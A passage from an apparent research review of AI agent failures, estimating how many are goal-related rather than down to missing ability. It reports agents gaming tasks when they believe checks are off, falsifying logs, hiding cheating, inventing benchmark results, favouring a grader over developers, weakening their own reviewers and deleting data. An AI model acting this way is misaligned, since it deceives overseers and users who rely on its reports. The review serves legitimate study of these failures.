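Conversely, a run can pass even though the agent did the work badly. Luan and colleagues describe a team that had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The pages it retrieved didn't contain the weather data. In one repeated run, the team answered 30%, saying that it relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted the answer. With two other methods, the team reported more honestly that it couldn't determine the rate, and both runs failed.

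Such flawed passes may be common, although there is little evidence outside debates. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without knowing their outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Many of these errors were probably minor or later corrected. But errors in a passing run can also be serious, as when Rahman and colleagues' agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still passed.

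Researchers who read only failed runs miss these cases, and they can also mistake a common behavior for a cause of failure. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, for example, reasoning errors were as common in the successes as in the failures, but someone who read only the failures might name these errors as a leading cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues found one run in their sample with a correct answer but a faulty procedure, and left it out of their results.

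### The main studies side by side

The next two tables bring together the studies that give the clearest shares. The first shows what each one counted.

| Study | Models or systems | Unit counted | Labels per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Seven teams, mostly with GPT-4o or models of its generation | Labels in 1,642 trajectories | A trajectory can have several |
| Barke and colleagues | Customer-service, cloud and web agents, and two older collections | 170 failed runs | 1 |
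| Zhao and colleagues | Seven models from 2025 | 1,184 failed runs | 1 root cause |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet | 1,995 failed runs | 1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Mostly unrecorded | 16,118 episodes that a developer objected to | About 1.3 symptoms |
| Luan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in three teams | 536 failed runs | 2.8, with one marked as the main problem |
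| Wang, Wen and colleagues | Older teams, most of them with GPT-4o | 95 failed runs | 1 origin and 2.9 MAST symptoms |
| Jang and colleagues | Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 | 422 failed runs | 1 |
| Advani | Eight model families, including GPT-5.2 | 1,730 failed runs | 1 |

The second table shows each study's closest result for each of the five kinds of failure. A dash means the study has no suitable category.

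| Study | Missing ability | Lost context | Misread or broken instructions | Stopping at the wrong time | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | – | 2.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% too early, 12.4% unaware of when to stop | – |
| Barke and colleagues | – | – | 24% didn't follow instructions or the plan, 8% misunderstood the goal | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32.8% | Included under instructions | 14.9% | 18% gave up soon after lock-in | 26% fabricated evidence |
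| Wang, Bai and colleagues | – | 18.3% for GPT-5-mini, 2.2% for Claude | 25.9% of operating-system failures | – | – |
| Tang and colleagues | – | 4.3% | 27.0% misread intent, 38.3% broke a stated constraint | – | 22.6% inaccurate reports |
| Luan and colleagues | – | – | 82% of runs, 23% as the main problem | Repetition or no progress: 54% of runs, 13% as the main problem | – |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | – | – | 52% | 23% too early | – |
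| Jang and colleagues | – | – | – | 49% stopped early, 51% ran out of steps | – |
| Advani | – | – | – | – | 36% false success |

The shares in a column don't show what is typical, because even figures for the same label can differ widely. For the MAST label for breaking the task specification, Cemri and colleagues report 11.8%, while Wang, Wen and colleagues report 52%. Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 52% is a share of runs, and because each run has 2.9 labels on average, the same 49 cases make up only about 18% of the labels. The rest of the gap could come from different runs or different judges.

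Only Zhao and colleagues have a general category for missing ability, so their 32.8% can't be checked against the other studies, which have a dash there. Those studies have to count such failures under other categories, which raises those shares.

Comparisons within a study are much safer when the tasks and the labelling rule stay the same. It is fair to compare ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks, or the models that reviewed the same folders in OverclaimBench. If the agents fail at different rates, the shares should be calculated from all runs rather than only failed runs, because in the subagent experiment the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose while users received fewer misleading reports.

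It is also fair to compare two ways of labeling the same runs, because any difference comes from the labeling rule. Luan and colleagues did this when they counted both every problem and the main one. Across studies, it is reasonable to compare the direction of a result if the method didn't predetermine it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that faults typically enter 18% of the way through a run, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that decisive errors come early. But Wang, Wen and colleagues told their annotator to look for the earliest fault, so their result adds only limited support.

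## What share of failures looks goal-related rather than competence-related?

In a goal-related failure, the explanation is what the agent was trying to achieve, such as looking successful, and not what it was able to do. Most failure taxonomies have no category for motive. Zhao and colleagues, for example, sort every root cause under epistemic errors, competence or the environment. If an agent ignored a requirement because ignoring it earned a better score, their labels would record only a neglected requirement. We therefore have to infer the share of goal-related failures from other evidence, and three questions help:

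- **Does the agent behave differently when it expects a check or a different way of scoring?** If it cuts corners only when it thinks nobody will notice, lack of skill is a poor explanation.
- **Could the agent have done the task, or honestly reported that it hadn't?** An agent with no other option reveals little about its aims.
- **Do repeated runs go wrong in the same direction?** A stable aim should push errors one way, while slips should scatter.

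Changing what an agent believes gives the strongest evidence, because its abilities stay the same.

### Switching a check back on

In August 2026, a group of researchers looked for the causes of task gaming, meaning actions that make a task look complete without completing it. In their most realistic test, Performance Dashboard, an agent had to cut the running time of a program that draws charts from about 250 milliseconds to under 150. The agent had a script that measured the time and compared the new charts with the old ones. The project's automatic checks normally tested both speed and chart output, but a technical problem had switched that test off. Finished work was merged without human review. The instructions told the agent to mark its work as ready if it met the target, and otherwise to leave it as a draft and undo its changes.

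Most models met the target about one time in three. In 2 of 77 runs, DeepSeek v4 Pro got under 150 milliseconds by changing how the charts looked, noted in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and marked the work as ready. In one of these runs, it had already undone such changes twice because they altered the charts, but it made the change again at step 112 and didn't mention it when describing the work.

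The researchers then restarted this run many times from just before that decision. In some restarts, the agent received a notice that the missing test was back on and that its work had to pass it, and it no longer gamed the task. In others, it received a notice that the test was still off, and it gamed the task about as often as it did with no notice. The agent's skills and its reminders about the test were much the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior came from its belief about the test.

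In a weaker experiment, the researchers prevented the agent from writing about the missing check at the moment it decided to cheat. Gaming fell from 53 of 82 restarts (65%) to 40 of 77 (52%), a difference that could be due to chance. The agent had noted the missing check several times earlier in the run, so it may still have treated the check as missing.

Another run ended in much the same way but failed this test. The computer was overloaded, and the timing script sometimes gave readings of around 800 milliseconds. DeepSeek never got a reading under 150 milliseconds. It added up some partial measurements of its own, concluded that the program would be fast enough on a less busy machine, and marked the work as ready. In restarts from just before that decision, it marked the work as ready 73 times out of 96 (76%). When it learned that the test was back on, it did so 55 times out of 57 (96%).

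An agent trying to avoid detection should have become more cautious. This agent's reasoning suggests that it was content to rely on the test result, which is fairly sensible once a test exists. But it wasn't simply mistaken either. In 38 of 100 restarts of the noisy run, its description of the work included benchmark results it had never obtained, though its reasoning showed no plan to invent them.

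### Graders, scores and secret files

The researchers also varied who would check the work. DeepSeek had to add a script that blocked any change to a project unless every file in the project passed a type checker, a program that looks for a common kind of coding error. The project already contained 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 runs, DeepSeek didn't fix them, usually because its script checked only the files being changed.

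The agent gamed the task less when the prompt said that the script would be reviewed. The notice also repeated that the script must cover every file, so some of the improvement may have come from a clearer instruction. But that doesn't easily explain why gaming fell less when the reviewer was a simple text-matching program than when it was a senior engineer, since the notices used nearly the same words for every reviewer. When told that the text-matching program would check the script, the agent often guessed that the right command only had to appear somewhere in it.

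Scoring also affected the agent's behavior. In a programming puzzle, one of six tests wrongly listed 7 as not prime, so no correct program could pass them all. When a single failed test meant a score of zero, DeepSeek was more than ten times as likely to write a program that deliberately gave the wrong answer as when it could earn partial credit. This doesn't show an intention to deceive, because an agent might reasonably think the user wanted it to pass the tests.

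The evidence that an agent knowingly broke the rules is much clearer for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It had 15 tries to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The rules prohibited learning the number any other way and required the agent to submit −1 if it couldn't solve the puzzle. But the agent could open a file that contained the number.

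| What the agent expected | Runs in which it cheated | What it did in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer would count | 41 of 98 | – |
| A grader would also read its log of guesses | 45 of 94 | Falsified the log in 26 of 45 |
| Its written summary would also count | 50 of 89 | Hid the cheating in 46 of 50 |

The agent cheated much less often when it was told that a grader would review its commands, which would have shown that it had opened the file. It couldn't have mistaken opening the file for following instructions, because it had a clear rule and an honest way to give up.

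Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek seem to have had some tendency to finish the charts task for its own sake, not only to look successful. When the researchers told them that the project had been cancelled and no more work was needed, both often kept trying to reach the target, though nobody would have credited them for it.

These experiments show that beliefs about checking can cause task gaming. The researchers don't estimate how much task gaming these beliefs cause. Their main results come from a few models and a handful of invented tasks, and they chose tasks that were likely to produce gaming.

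### Whose wishes does a model follow?

A model may recognise a notice about grading as a test and adjust its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the model's beliefs through training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

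They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and office memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the models had no example to imitate. The measure is the gap between the two copies:

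$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the model shows a behaviour $f$. $G_f$ means the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the developer prefers the opposite. A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference over the developer's.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party and tested whether the gap identified that party. It did in most cases. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

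They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
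|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second belief as the comparison, about nine in ten of the late version's broken promises (78/87) depended on what it believed about the grader, compared with four in ten of the early version's (16/40). The gap also widened in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The late version was evidently able to be honest in both tests.

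Even choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, moved towards the grader's supposed preference during training. The average over 14 coding tests rose clearly, but the evidence was mixed for two of the four main tests. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that others had trained to cheat. On one style choice, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, against 33 for the original model.

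These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to serve its grader at the expense of its users or developers. They don't measure what share of ordinary failures is goal-related. The promise test forces a choice between honesty and completing the task, a conflict that most failed runs don't contain. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation, so a model may show it in coding but not in conversation.

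### Could the agent have been honest?

An agent may game a task because it has no good alternative. In the puzzle with the faulty test, the agent couldn't edit the test or contact the user. When the researchers gave it a tool for asking the user a question, it wrote deliberately wrong programs in 0.4% of runs instead of 12.2%. When it could correct the test, the rate was 0.04%. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave stuck agents a way to hand over to a human. High rates of gaming in tests without such options are therefore a poor guide to how often agents will game tasks when they can ask for help.

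Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, gave agents a tool for requesting missing facts in 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five necessary facts removed or obscured, and agents got useful answers only if they asked specific questions. Agents solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts from the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

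This benchmark is unusual in having an "alignment" group of failure labels, which Trinh and colleagues define as pursuing the wrong objective or fabricating information to complete the task. The table gives the combined results on database tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Alignment label | Meaning | Agent couldn't ask (596 labels) | Agent could ask (551 labels) |
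|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Redefined the goal from the outset | 51 (8.6%) | 67 (12.2%) |
| Self-assessment | Had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway | 21 (3.5%) | 37 (6.7%) |
| Fabrication | Invented something to fill a gap | 6 (1.0%) | 4 (0.7%) |
| Completion | Deliberately cut the scope or gamed the evaluation | 4 (0.7%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| All four | | 82 (13.8%) | 110 (20.0%) |

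The 14% and 20% figures would be poor estimates of goal-related failure. About three fifths of these labels are for strategy, and the example Trinh and colleagues give looks like an ordinary misreading of instructions, which is how most other researchers would count it. GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge, without recognising that it had changed the task.

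The self-assessment and completion labels come closest to showing motive, because both require the agent to have known or intended something. Together they make up 4.2% of the labels when the agent couldn't ask questions and 7.1% when it could. But the agent's aim isn't always clear even in these cases. In the typical database case, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. An empty result hardly looks like success, and without a tool for asking questions, submitting one may have been the closest Claude could get to saying it had no answer.

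The higher share among agents that could ask is more troubling because those agents had an honest way to make progress, though they didn't necessarily know how to use it. The GPT models rarely asked anything, and many questions were too vague to get an answer. After Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with rewards for useful questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The training could have taught it a skill, given it a reason to use a skill it already had, or both.

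The labels come from Claude Sonnet 4. Its labels were nearly the same when it labelled the same runs again (kappa 0.928), but it could have repeated the same mistakes. The researchers read random samples and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreements, but they didn't report how often people agreed with the model's labels. The samples are also small. Knowing submission makes up 45% of Claude's alignment failures, but that is 9 cases out of 20.

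### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Suppose an agent's program passes a software test in 3 of 10 runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.3 and the target is 1. Squared bias is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. They add up to 0.70, which is the failure rate. Variance makes up 0.21/0.70 = 30% of the error, a share that Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

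For a single test, this share is always the same as the pass rate $p$:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

A test that the agent never passes therefore counts as pure bias, whether the agent lacks the skill, misreads the task the same way each time or cheats in every run. Under this formula, variance makes up only about 7% of the error in the Toolathlon runs that Lee studied. That figure largely reflects how many tasks the models failed in all three runs, and is not evidence about their goals.

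Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard tasks need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

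Size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

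The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several critics object to this inference. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that bias from lack of ability is different from bias that reflects what a model is inclined to do. The small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they couldn't do the task, so their results are weak evidence about misaligned goals. RobertM adds that variance could make up a high share of a model's error simply because the model makes very few errors of any kind, and that the results on model size were mixed at best.

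*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. Perhaps a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can support many. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if the models had no special tendency to lose consistency. A third critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

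Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the paper, accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised the post to explain that the paper's measure covers only the makeup of the errors. He defended the paper itself, arguing that the link with task length was extremely robust and that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias. The correlation with task length is robust, but the critic's explanation for it remains possible.

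The second point is true only if the model acts on its goal in most runs. DeepSeek made its hidden change to the charts in 2 of 77 runs. An event this rare counts almost entirely as variance across repeated runs, yet restarting the run showed that the change depended on the missing check. How consistently a failure occurs is therefore not enough, alone, to tell whether it is goal-related.

The paper's choice of tasks also limits its relevance to task gaming. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks matched the intended one fairly well. Where the two match poorly, they expect bias to become the larger part of the error as models improve. Researchers suspect that agents learn to look successful in these poorly matched cases.

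### The case for apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on agents stopping early, argues that such agents already have a general tendency to try to look successful, even at the expense of other aims. His evidence comes mainly from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, they oversold their results, played down problems and sometimes cheated without making it clear.

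Some of his observations bear on whether agents behave differently depending on who checks their work. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often replied that it was a documented limitation or future work, and the reviewer often accepted this. The agent was much more responsive when a human user merely hinted that something was missing. When agents started their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that made the review less critical. Runs in which the agent cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that had achieved more.

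Greenblatt thinks a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning drives most of the behaviour. He doesn't conclude that the agents have a coherent hidden goal or intend sabotage, and he says he hasn't seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. He also says that for many of his examples it is unclear how much of the problem is due to alignment and how much to ability.

He acknowledges that many people disagree with him, especially at AI companies, and that Anthropic's reports on the two models would lead readers to expect much better behaviour. His unusual use of the models may explain part of the difference, and he expects these problems to be much rarer when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. His essay is good evidence that the behaviour exists, but it can't show how common it is.

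The August experiments partly support him. DeepSeek invented results in its favour, and its gaming sometimes depended on whether a check would catch it. But the experiments involved different models and more blatant cheating than he describes, and in the noisy run the agent seemed to have persuaded itself that its claims were true. If he is right, the clearest sign should be in agents' reports. An agent might fail in a different way on every run but claim success each time. The one-sided errors in *AgentSWE*'s final reports fit this pattern, but honest mistakes could also explain them.

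### A low count and a high count

No one has yet changed the beliefs of agents in a representative sample of failed runs, so any estimate of the share of goal-related failures must be a range. Where that range lies depends on what counts as goal-related.

| What counts as goal-related | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Motive shown by experiment | DeepSeek's hidden changes to the charts | 2 of 77 runs, or about 4% of failures |
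| Every run with fabricated evidence | Zhao and colleagues, terminal tasks | 26% of failed runs |
| Every false claim of success | Advani, customer service | 36% of failed runs |
| Every broken constraint or inaccurate report | Tang and colleagues, real coding sessions | 38% to 61% of episodes |

The narrow count includes only failures that an experiment like the one with the missing test shows to be goal-related. The 4% assumes that DeepSeek met the target as often as most models did, which would leave about 51 failures. It also assumes that both of DeepSeek's hidden changes had the same cause, although the researchers restarted only one of the runs. With two cases in 77 runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from well under 1% to about 9%. The count is too low if many agents hide their reasons, because it treats every failure without experimental evidence as having some other cause.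 However, the task was designed to tempt agents, so the count could be too high for ordinary work.

The broad count includes every misleading report and every breach of a rule that the agent could have known about. The figure for coding sessions is a range because broken constraints make up 38% of the episodes and inaccurate reports 23%, with an unknown overlap. OverclaimBench, which is designed to provoke overclaims, would give a figure of 80% of incomplete reviews. The broad count assumes that a misleading report was meant to mislead and that an agent understood each rule it broke. Both assumptions are often false. Some agents believed that a faulty repair had worked, and others missed a rule or had lost it from their context.

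Much of the difference between the two counts comes from misleading reports about tasks that had already failed. In Zhao and colleagues' terminal tasks, 26% of failed runs contained fabrication, but only 16% of that fabrication began before lock-in, so only about 4% of failed runs contained fabrication that started early enough to have caused the failure. In the other runs with fabrication, the agent failed first and then hid the failure. These runs should not count as goal-related if the question is why the task went wrong, but they may count if the question is whether the agent was honest with its user.

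Neither count includes runs in which the agent gamed the task and fooled the checker, because those runs are recorded as successes. This omission could be serious for the strongest models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.
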